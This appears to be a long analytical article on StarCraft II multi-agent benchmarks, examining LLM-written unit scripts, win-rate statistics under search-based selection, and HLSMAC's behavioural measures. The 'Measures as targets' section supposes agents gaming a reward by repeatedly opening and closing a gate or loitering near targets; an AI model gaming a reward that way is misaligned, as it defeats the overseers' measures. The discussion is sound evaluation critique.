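The revised script took 520 points of damage in total, against 311 for the first, but it won every battle. Its Stalkers retreated further after shooting and when their health or shields ran low, which gave the shields time to recharge. The two Stalkers started with 160 shield points between them and absorbed more than twice that. Total damage taken would have made the better script look worse, so it helps to report damage to health and shields separately.

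The figures also suggest that the revised script's perfect record was less secure than it looks, because its wins were no safer than the first script's. The Stalkers have 160 points of health between them, which don't recharge. Under the revised script they finished with about 45 on average, so they lost about 115 per battle. If they lost all 160 in each of the first script's six defeats, they lost about 112 in each of its four wins.

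### Results on the 23 scenarios

The table lists the win rates from the 2026 paper, with the number of rounds each search took in brackets.

| Wins in ten battles | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3m (2), 3s_vs_3z (3), 2m_vs_1z (4), 8m (5), 1c3s5z (11), so_many_baneling (11), 3s_vs_4z (14), 3s_vs_5z (14), bane_vs_bane (14), MMM (15), corridor (17), 2c_vs_64zg (18), 10m_vs_11m (19), 3s5z (22), 2s_vs_1sc (23), 2s3z (31), 25m (32) |
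| 9 | 8m_vs_9m (22), 27m_vs_30m (35) |
| 0 | 5m_vs_6m, 3s5z_vs_3s6z, MMM2, 6h_vs_8z |

The paper labels these figures "Plan Rounds", but they match the 2024 version's figures for coding rounds. Its "Code Rounds" figures are the 2025 version's averages for the smaller model.

The zeros mean the search found no winning script within its limit. Trained agents can do well on the same four scenarios, where MAPPO had won between 84% and 91% of battles by 2021. *PolicyEvolve* (2025), a later paper on policies written as code, overlooks these failures when it credits the method with near-perfect win rates on both simple and complex SMAC tasks.

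The difficult scenarios were also different for scripts. The search took 31 rounds on 2s3z, where the simple heuristic of 2019 had won 90% of battles, but only 17 on corridor. The map description given to the planner probably helped on corridor, because it included the narrow passage. Deng and colleagues found it hard to produce a winning script without that information.

### From test result to training reward

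In the 2025 version, the researchers used the scripts to train a model with 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the original's 236 billion. A language model first rewrote the scripts to add variety while keeping their tactics. The researchers then ran the new scripts in test battles and used an 80% win rate to separate good scripts from bad ones. Scripts that crashed formed a third group. The researchers trained the small model to imitate the good scripts, then to prefer them to the bad ones.

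Ten battles are enough to separate strong scripts from weak ones only roughly. If a script needs eight wins to pass, one with a true win rate of 70% passes 38% of the time, and one with a true win rate of 90% fails 7% of the time. A few wrong labels do little harm in a large training set, but the same errors matter more in a published score for a single script.

In the final stage, the win rate became the reward. The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model write a group of scripts for the same task and compares each script's reward with the others:

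advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Scripts with a positive advantage become more likely. An appendix shows four scripts for 2s3z with rewards of −0.5, 0, 0.2 and 1. If these scripts formed one group, their advantages would be −1.25, −0.32, 0.05 and 1.53. The reward of −0.5 must include a penalty, because a win rate can't be negative.

The appendix gives the same strategy and apparently the same code for the scripts with rewards of 0.2 and 1. The same script would win two of ten battles in one test and all ten in another at most about once in 8,000 pairs of tests. A copying error is therefore a more likely explanation than chance, and readers can't tell from this example what made the best script better.

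Using only the win rate as the reward discards the information in the damage figures. If every script in a group runs without errors but loses all its battles, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from them. Adding damage to the reward would help, but it would bring back the drawbacks of SMAC's shaped reward.

During this training, shorter answers tended to have higher win rates. Deng and colleagues suggest that extra tactics waste actions. In 3m, for example, a Marine that retreats too early weakens the team's fire.

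### Ten battles after a search

The 95% interval for ten wins out of ten extends down to 69%, but it is valid only if the researcher chose the script before the test. A search that ends when a script wins all ten battles breaks this condition, because it selects the script by its test result.

A script with a true win rate of 70% wins ten out of ten with probability 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. If a search produces 35 such scripts, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is

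1 − (1 − 0.028)³⁵ ≈ 63%.

If each script has a true win rate of 80%, testing 15 scripts raises that chance to 82%. Fifteen is the median number of rounds in the 19 successful searches.

In a real search, the 35 scripts vary in quality. Some crash or lose every battle, and later ones may be much better. The chance that a script with a perfect record is a good one therefore depends on the mix of candidates. Suppose every candidate wins either 95% or 70% of its battles. If half are the stronger kind, a script that wins all ten battles has about a 95% chance of being a stronger one. If only one in 20 is, that chance drops to 53%.

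The 17 perfect scores don't solve this problem, because a search that stops once a script wins all ten battles produces a score of 100% whenever it stops early, whether the script's true win rate is 75% or 100%. Those 170 straight wins would be very strong evidence of a high average win rate if the scripts hadn't been selected this way.

Testing each script in new battles after the search would remove this bias, but neither the preprint nor the 2026 paper describes such a test. The 2024 table refers to ten-battle "validation", and Deng and colleagues say they tested each script in ten episodes with different random seeds. Either phrase could mean the ten battles that ended the search. In the 2s_vs_1sc example, the process stops immediately after the ten wins.

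On 10m_vs_11m, the 2024 version reported a win rate of 60% and the 2026 paper reports 100%, both after 19 rounds. The researchers may have improved the script. If it was the same one, chance could explain the difference, because a script with a true win rate of 80% wins six or fewer of ten battles 12% of the time and all ten 11% of the time.

Testing each of the 19 successful scripts in 100 new battles would take 1,900 battles, while the searches may have used up to 3,120. If a script won all 100, its true win rate would be at least 96%, at the same level of confidence.

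### The case for scripts

Deng and colleagues argue that scripts have advantages over trained networks because people can read them, they take few battles to develop, and they can work on other scenarios without changes.

The clearest advantage of the scripts is that they show why a unit acts as it does in a form people can read, which a neural network's weights don't. In the revised 2s_vs_1sc script, for example, a Stalker retreats when its shield falls below 20%, and a person can find that rule and change the threshold.

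Searching for a script also takes far fewer battles than training a team. Even the longest search, 35 rounds on 27m_vs_30m, used at most 350 battles. At SMAC's limit of 180 steps per battle, that is at most 63,000 steps, compared with the ten million that many trained teams use. However, the language model's training data already included information about StarCraft II and examples of bot code, so the two methods don't start from the same point. This difference doesn't matter to someone who only needs a working script.

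The evidence that scripts can be reused on other maps is weaker, because Deng and colleagues support it with videos and pictures and give no win rates. They report that a script from 8m also worked on 3m, one from 3s5z worked on 2s3z, and one from 3s_vs_4z worked against three or five Zealots. Rules such as "attack the closest enemy" apply to any number of units, whereas a standard SMAC network has a fixed number of inputs and actions.

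They also believe the scripts are less likely to exploit loopholes in the game. Testing the scripts against the varied opponents in SMAC-Hard would check this, but the papers report no such test. One reason for doubt is that the planner is given the enemy's order in advance, and its tactics may depend on that information.

### Models that choose every move

A language model can also control the units directly during the battle. *LLM-PySC2* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2024) tested six models this way on six SMAC scenarios, with 20 games per model on each scenario (50 for GPT-3.5). The highest win rates were 50% on 1c3s5z and 25% on 2s3z, both far below those of the simple heuristic of 2019. No model won more than 5% of its games on any of the other four scenarios.

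Li and colleagues also reported the value of the enemy units killed divided by the value of the allied units lost. On 3s_vs_3z, where no model won a game, this ratio ranged from 0 to 0.15. The models' scripts often left Stalkers standing still while Zealots attacked them, although kiting is the obvious response.

Direct control was still difficult for newer models in 2026. *JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a fast model called JEV to choose each unit's actions, first alone and then with tactical plans from GPT-6 Astra. It tested both versions in three battles on each of 35 SMAC-Hard maps.

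| | JEV alone | JEV with GPT-6 plans |
|---|---|---|
| Wins in 105 battles | 3 | 7 |
| Average share of enemy units killed | 16.5% | 37.7% |
| Battles with no enemy killed | 55 | 18 |
| Battles with at least half the enemies killed | 14 | 39 |

Four extra wins in 105 battles could easily be chance. The share of enemies killed is much stronger evidence of improvement, because it rose on 25 maps and fell on only three. On 3m it rose from zero to 67%, still without a win. The planning may not account for all of the gain, since Ma and colleagues also improved how the system described and carried out actions.

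These results don't show that language models are bad at StarCraft combat in general. In *AVA* (Ma, Fu and colleagues, 2025), models that read both images and text won 75% to 90% of battles without training on the task, while the best trained agents reached 19% after five million steps. That paper uses its own 21 scenarios, so neither figure is a SMAC score.

### Scripts with more information than SMAC's agents

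The ten-battle scores are also hard to compare with those of trained agents because the scripts play under different rules. A python-sc2 script controls the whole army. It can use the exact position and cooldown of every allied unit and send a unit to any point on the map. An agent in SMAC has only its own limited view, moves in four directions and doesn't observe cooldowns.

The revised 2s_vs_1sc script uses this. When one Stalker is reloading and the other is ready, the script orders the ready one to attack. Two SMAC agents would have to estimate each other's cooldowns from what they had seen. A script's 100% on this scenario therefore comes from central control, while QMIX's 100% in 2019 came from separate agents.

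Experiments by Foerster and colleagues showed that such differences can change a fixed tactic's win rate by more than 30 points. Nobody has run the python-sc2 scripts through SMAC's ordinary interface, so the size of the effect on their scores is unknown.

Systems that control units directly have similar problems. Li and colleagues advise against comparing their results with those of trained agents, because their models command units in groups and act at a different frequency. Ma and colleagues state that JEV-Star uses central control with shared vision. *Closed-Loop Vision-Language Planning for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) tells each model to rely on local observations, but its prompt also refers to a shared minimap that can reveal enemies that the unit cannot see.

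### Scripts under SMAC's own rules

In November 2026, Zhang, Cui and colleagues published a fairer comparison in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World*. They had a coding agent running GPT-6 Astra write a separate policy for each unit. During battles, each policy received only its unit's observation, previous action and list of valid actions, which is the same information a QMIX agent receives.

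The coding agent could read SMAC's source code and use up to 1,600 battles to develop its policies. It then kept the version with the highest win rate in a test of 100 battles. The table shows average win rates in percent from three independent attempts, and results for scripts written without access to the source code.

| Scenario | Scripts, with source code | Scripts, without source code | QMIX, two million steps |
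|---|---|---|---|
| 3s_vs_5z | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| 8m_vs_9m | 85 | 79 | 95 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 100 | 93 | 6 |
| corridor | 99 | 94 | 0 |

A script can therefore win without central control. The scripts also succeeded on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where the earlier method had found no winning script even with central control. Access to the source code seems to have mattered less than the model's existing knowledge and its practice battles, since scripts written without the source code still had win rates of at least 93% on three scenarios.

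These scores are much more reliable than those from ten battles because the tests are larger. Zhang and colleagues describe separate tests with new random seeds, but they also call the figures in this comparison development scores, so some selection bias may remain. Over 16 tests of 100 battles, a script with a true win rate of 97% would have a 54% chance of at least one perfect score, while a script with a true win rate of 90% would have almost no chance.

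QMIX is a weak baseline here, since a better-trained version by Hu and colleagues won nearly every battle on corridor and 3s5z_vs_3s6z. The scripts' main advantage is that they need little experience. On corridor, they first reached an 80% win rate after an average of about 48,000 steps.

The scripts also depend less on the shaped reward than QMIX does. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a sparse reward and removed the shaping terms from the source code. The scripts still won every battle on three scenarios, but their win rate fell to 56% on 8m_vs_9m. QMIX won no battles on any of the four.

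In the published code for 3s5z_vs_3s6z, the team coordinates without communication. Every Zealot ranks the visible enemy Stalkers by health, shields and distance using the same formula, so several often choose the same target. A Stalker retreats if a Zealot comes within 2.8 map units, or within 5.7 if the Stalker has just fired. The code tracks each Stalker's shots because SMAC hides the cooldown.

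The code also contains special opening moves and a rule that changes how Stalkers retreat during the first 25 steps. Such timed rules may work from SMAC's fixed starting positions but fail from others. This dependence on starting positions would be much harder to find in a neural network.

The scripts also did worse when the sight range was cut from 9 to 5. Before any revision, their win rate fell from 100% to 6% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z and from 85% to 4% on 8m_vs_9m. The coding agent then revised them once without playing more battles, after which they won 34% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z but only 2% on 8m_vs_9m. At the same range, QMIX won 31% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z and 95% on 8m_vs_9m.

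Zhang and colleagues also counted allied deaths. QMIX lost almost all its units on corridor and 3s5z_vs_3s6z, but this adds little because it also lost almost all its battles there. The deaths on 8m_vs_9m are more informative. QMIX won more often than the scripts on that map, 95% to 85%, but lost 86% of its Marines, while the scripts lost 54%. On average, QMIX ended a battle with about one of its eight Marines alive, and the scripts ended with almost four.

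## 2025: measuring how a battle was won

Allied deaths are one measure of how a battle was won. *HLSMAC* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a wider set of such measures, along with 12 new StarCraft II scenarios. Each scenario calls for a particular plan from the Thirty-Six Stratagems, a classical Chinese collection of proverbs about cunning tactics.

### Twelve stratagems

The maps are much larger than SMAC's, and units can use special abilities such as burrowing. A team can often win without killing the whole enemy army, for example by destroying a building.

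In wwjz, 14 enemy units attack the team's main building, and the team's seven Zealots are too far away to save it. If the Zealots approach the enemy's base instead, a trigger in the map file sends the whole enemy army home. The enemy's fast vehicles arrive before its Marines, so the Zealots can fight each group separately. A team can learn to set off this trigger by trial and error, much as SMAC teams learned to exploit their scripted enemy.

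The last column gives the highest average win rate of any algorithm, in percent. These figures come from the later conference version, *HLSMAC* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

| Scenario | Stratagem | Intended plan | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| adcc | Secretly March to Chencang | Burrow or go around the advancing enemy, then attack its base | 88 |
| dhls | Lure the Tiger Down the Mountain | Draw the defenders away with a few units while the rest attack the base | 29 |
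| fkwz | Exchange the Role of Guest for That of Host | Fly Zealots into the enemy base to destroy a production building | 0 |
| gmzz | Shut the Door to Catch the Thief | Lower a gate, let the Zerglings in and raise it behind them | 82 |
| jctq | Shed Your Skin Like the Golden Cicada | Burrow and escape underground | 3 |
| jdsr | Kill with a Borrowed Sword | Take control of the enemy's Colossus | 99 |
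| sdjx | Clamour in the East, Attack in the West | Threaten one base with Medivacs and destroy the other with Marines | 94 |
| swct | Lure Your Enemy onto the Roof, Then Take Away the Ladder | Fly to the enemy's hilltop base and block the ramp | 31 |
| tlhz | Replace the Beams with Rotten Timbers | Put up a building that releases extra units when the enemy destroys it | 0 |
| wwjz | Besiege Wei to Rescue Zhao | Attack the enemy's base so that its army abandons the siege | 97 |
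| wzsy | Create Something from Nothing | Scare the enemy away with illusory units | 97 |
| yqgz | To Catch Something, First Let It Go | Sacrifice a few Zerglings to lure the enemy out of its defences | 0 |

The 2025 version tested 21 algorithms on all 12 scenarios. The win rate was zero for 198 of the 252 algorithm-scenario pairs (nearly 80%), and 19 of the other 54 pairs were on one scenario, jdsr. A human player won on every scenario, so all 12 are winnable.

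The algorithms that scored 0% may still be capable of such plans. Each had one training run of two million steps with default settings, and the reward subtracted points for the team's own losses, which can discourage fighting. When Hong and colleagues trained the nine best algorithms three times each, the win rate of Qatten, a relative of QMIX, rose from 0% to an average of 29% on dhls. The standard deviation of 41 points implies that one run won about 87% of its battles and the other two won none.

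Language models also did badly, even when given the solution. Four models played 432 battles, with instructions that ranged from the stratagem's name and an explanation to the full intended solution. They won three battles, only one of which was among the 144 where they had the solution. On gmzz, GPT-5 often raised the gate right after lowering it, before the Zerglings were inside. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so newer models may do better.

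### Five measures of behaviour

In the swct scenario, for example, the team has four Sentries, which can block a path with a temporary barrier called a Force Field, and a Warp Prism, a flying transport. Ten Zerglings guard the way to the enemy's main building, the Hatchery. The team wins by destroying the Hatchery or killing all the Zerglings.

Suppose the Warp Prism carries the Sentries to the Hatchery, where the Sentries block the ramp and destroy the building, and one Sentry dies. The five measures would describe this battle as follows.

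| Measure | Formula | In this battle |
|---|---|---|
| Target proximity frequency (TPF) | (1/NM) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(dᵢⱼ ≤ L) | High, because the units stay near the Hatchery |
| Target directional alignment (TDA) | (1/NM) Σᵢ Σⱼ (vᵢⱼ · tᵢⱼ) / ‖tᵢⱼ‖² | Close to 1, because the units end up at the Hatchery |
| Critical target damage (CTD) | (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ Dᵢₖ / Dmaxₖ | 1, because the Hatchery loses all its health |
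| Ability utilisation frequency (AUF) | (1/N) Σᵢ Σₐ Aᵢₐ | One for each load, unload and Force Field |
| Unit survival rate (USR) | (1/N) Σᵢ (units left / units at start)ᵢ | 4/5 = 0.8 |

N is the number of battles and M the number of allied units. In TPF, dᵢⱼ is the distance between unit j and the target in battle i, L is usually 6, and 1(·) is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In TDA, v is the straight line from a unit's starting point to its final position, and t is the line from its starting point to the target. A unit that flies to the Hatchery and back scores 0, as does one that never moves, and a unit that ends up further away can score below 0. Dᵢₖ is the damage to targets of type k, Dmaxₖ is their total health, and Aᵢₐ is the number of uses of ability a.

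Some of the published numbers don't fit these definitions. TPF can't exceed 1 under the formula, but the results go up to 858, so they are probably counts of the moments that units spent in range. A human player's CTD on yqgz is 5.33, although two types of target should give about 2 at most. On jctq, a team loses only if all its Roaches die, yet algorithms that never won have survival rates between 24% and 51%. Comparing teams within a scenario is safer than interpreting the absolute values or averaging them across scenarios.

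The 2025 results for swct show how the measures separate teams:

| | Win rate | TPF | TDA | CTD | AUF | USR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human player | 100% | 589 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 7 | 1.00 |
| DOP | 19% | 169 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 50 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 209 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 8 | 0.20 |
| QMIX | 0% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

GPT-3.5 and QMIX both had a win rate of zero, but GPT-3.5 reached the Hatchery and lost most of its units, while QMIX stayed away and lost none.

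### Winning by another plan

DOP's wins on swct did not follow the stratagem closely. Its Warp Prism kept picking up Sentries and dropping them off, which protected them between attacks. Hong and colleagues describe this as rare in normal human play. DOP's damage to the Hatchery averaged 5% of its health, so DOP could have destroyed the Hatchery in at most about 5% of battles. If the win rate comes from the same battles, at least roughly three-quarters of DOP's wins came from killing all the Zerglings.

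The divergence is larger on adcc, where 16 Zerglings should avoid four advancing Hellbats (short-range flamethrower units) and attack the enemy's Command Center. The RIIT algorithm won 93% of battles there. In the replay, a few Zerglings distracted most of the Hellbats while the others attacked one Hellbat at a time, and the Zerglings advanced on the base only afterward. RIIT's average damage to the Command Center was 32%, so most of its wins probably came from killing the Hellbats. Across three training runs, win rates averaged 88% for RIIT on adcc and 13% for DOP on swct.

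Hong and colleagues take such cases as evidence that win rate alone doesn't capture strategic decision-making. That is fair with respect to the stratagem, but RIIT's team still divided its roles, used decoys and won under the stated rules. The designers had expected direct fighting to fail on adcc, so its success also means the scenario can be won without the plan it was built to test. The decoy plan on SMAC's corridor raised the same problem.

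Even use of the intended action can be poor evidence of the intended skill. On jdsr, an Infestor can take control of the enemy Colossus. Two of the 21 algorithms, DOP and VMIX, each used this ability once per battle, but DOP always won and VMIX never did. The count doesn't record which enemy the Infestor chose or what the rest of the team did.

### Correlation with winning

To check the measures, Hong and colleagues fitted a straight line relating each one to win rate and calculated R², the share of the variation in win rate between algorithms that the line accounts for. They excluded cases with a win rate of zero, which left six scenarios.

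| Measure | adcc | gmzz | jdsr | sdjx | wwjz | wzsy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical target damage | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Target proximity frequency | 0.09 | 0.19 | – | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Unit survival rate | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Target directional alignment | 0.00 | – | – | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Ability utilisation frequency | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | – | 0.13 | 0.21 |
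| Number of algorithms | 4 | 12 | 19 | 7 | 3 | 10 | |

Critical target damage has the highest average, but some of the values are calculated from very few algorithms. With only three algorithms, a pair of unrelated, normally distributed quantities would give an R² of at least 0.6 about 44% of the time, so the high values on wwjz are weak evidence.

Excluding the 18 algorithms that never won a battle on wwjz also affects the 2025 results. The R² for critical target damage is 0.97 for the three that won any, but 0.65 for all 21, mainly because several of the 18 damaged the Command Center heavily and still lost.

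A measure that correlates highly with win rate can also be redundant. On wzsy, the critical target is a Pylon, a small Protoss building, and destroying it wins the battle. Damage to the Pylon therefore almost repeats the win rate, and an R² of 0.99 is unsurprising. The measure could add much more for teams that always lose than for teams that win, but the correlation analysis left out the teams that always lose.

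A low correlation is just as hard to interpret, because the measure may be noisy or may describe something the win rate doesn't measure. Ability use has the lowest average R², but on gmzz it clearly separates the human expert from the algorithms. The expert used abilities twice, to lower the gate and then raise it, while the algorithms' averages ranged from 0 to 600 uses.

Testing many measures also produces some significant results by chance. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (Hawili, Altmann and colleagues, 2026) records up to 11,192 figures per game in five-a-side battles between fantasy characters. It compares 138 team measures with the ratings of nine systems. If no measure were related to the ratings, about seven would still pass a 5% significance test. After correction for the number of tests, one trend remained significant. The three scripted opponents, which had the lowest ratings, made 14% of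 their kills with one special attack, compared with 3–4% for the trained teams. *HLSMAC* reports its 25 R² values without such a correction.

### The designers' plan and the player's

Most of the *HLSMAC* measures depend on where the designers expected units to go. On the jctq map, four surrounded Roaches must escape, and two of the measures, TPF and TDA, track their movement towards a fixed point. The human player moved them almost directly away from that point and won with all four alive, but scored a TPF of 0 and a TDA of −0.99.

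The same thing happened on sdjx, where these two measures track the Medivacs' feint towards the enemy's main base. Six of the seven algorithms that won battles there had positive values for both measures, but the human player won with zero for both. The Medivacs may have turned back before they came within range, or the player may have won without the feint. Either way, a ranking by these measures would put those six algorithms above the human player, whose play was supposed to set the standard.

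Using unit survival as a measure requires fewer assumptions about how a battle should be won, but it still assumes that losses are bad. In the yqgz scenario, the intended strategy is to sacrifice Zerglings. All 21 algorithms kept at least 95% of their Zerglings, did no damage and never won, while the human player kept a third and won.

Hong and colleagues call their measures behavioural indicators, not exhaustive measures of strategic reasoning, and acknowledge that timing and deception are still hard to assess. They suggest having the map record key events, such as the moment an enemy is lured away. This would distinguish a gate used at the right moment from one opened and closed hundreds of times, but would tie the score even more closely to the expected plan.

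### Measures as targets

A measure that is harmless in a report can become misleading once agents train on it. If a team earned points for using abilities on gmzz, it could collect them by opening and closing the gate throughout the battle. COMA and sTAPE already averaged 600 uses there without winning. Rewarding proximity would have a similar flaw. QPLEX never won on gmzz either, but its TPF was 858, compared with 155 for the human player. These results show that high values don't require good play. They aren't evidence of deliberate gaming, since the algorithms did not train on these measures.

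Hawili and colleagues found from their records that teams were hiding at home and that healers were spending most of their healing on allies already at full health. They changed the training reward to penalise hiding and reward useful healing. This was a good use of the measures, but a high share of useful healing in the final teams is partly a result of the new reward, so it is weaker evidence that the teams learned to cooperate on their own.

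### When every team loses

These measures are most useful when teams have similar win rates. *RTSGameBench* (2026), which tests models that read images and text in strategy games, adds six measures because win rate barely distinguishes agents when it is close to 0% or 100%.

On wwjz, IQL and QPLEX both won nothing in the 2025 tests, but they failed in different ways.

| | Win rate | TPF | TDA | CTD | USR |
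|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 0% | 0 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| QPLEX | 0% | 196 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| dTAPE | 100% | 339 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Human player | 100% | 226 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

IQL's Zealots never approached the enemy base, so a researcher might look first at exploration. QPLEX's Zealots found the base and did more than half the damage needed to destroy it, so their problem came later, perhaps in the fight with the returning army.

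QPLEX's figures are also almost the same as those of the human player, who won. The player did not destroy the Command Center, so the win must have come from killing the enemy units, but none of the measures for this scenario count kills. These measures can show only roughly where QPLEX failed. A count of dead enemies, which SMAC already provides, would probably be more useful.

Hawili and colleagues diagnosed defeats more precisely using eight almost-lost positions, each with a verified way to win. Their nine systems won only 23 of 18,432 games, no better than random play. In five of the positions, nearly all losses came within two turns, usually because the enemy killed one badly wounded teammate. The healer's strongest ability was not ready until later, so the team had to save that teammate by moving and attacking well from the start. Researchers could not have identified this specific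 skill to train from the near-zero win rate alone.

Researchers can partly diagnose a team's failures without deciding how it ought to play. In *Two-Bridge*, Panda, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) let five Marines win either by reaching a marked location or by killing all the enemies. They counted each kind of win separately, and distinguished losses where the team died from losses where it ran out of time. Most failures were timeouts, and wins by combat were rare even against three Marines. More training in close combat alone would therefore be unlikely to fix most failures.

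SMAC could report the same split between timeouts and destroyed teams without running any extra battles.
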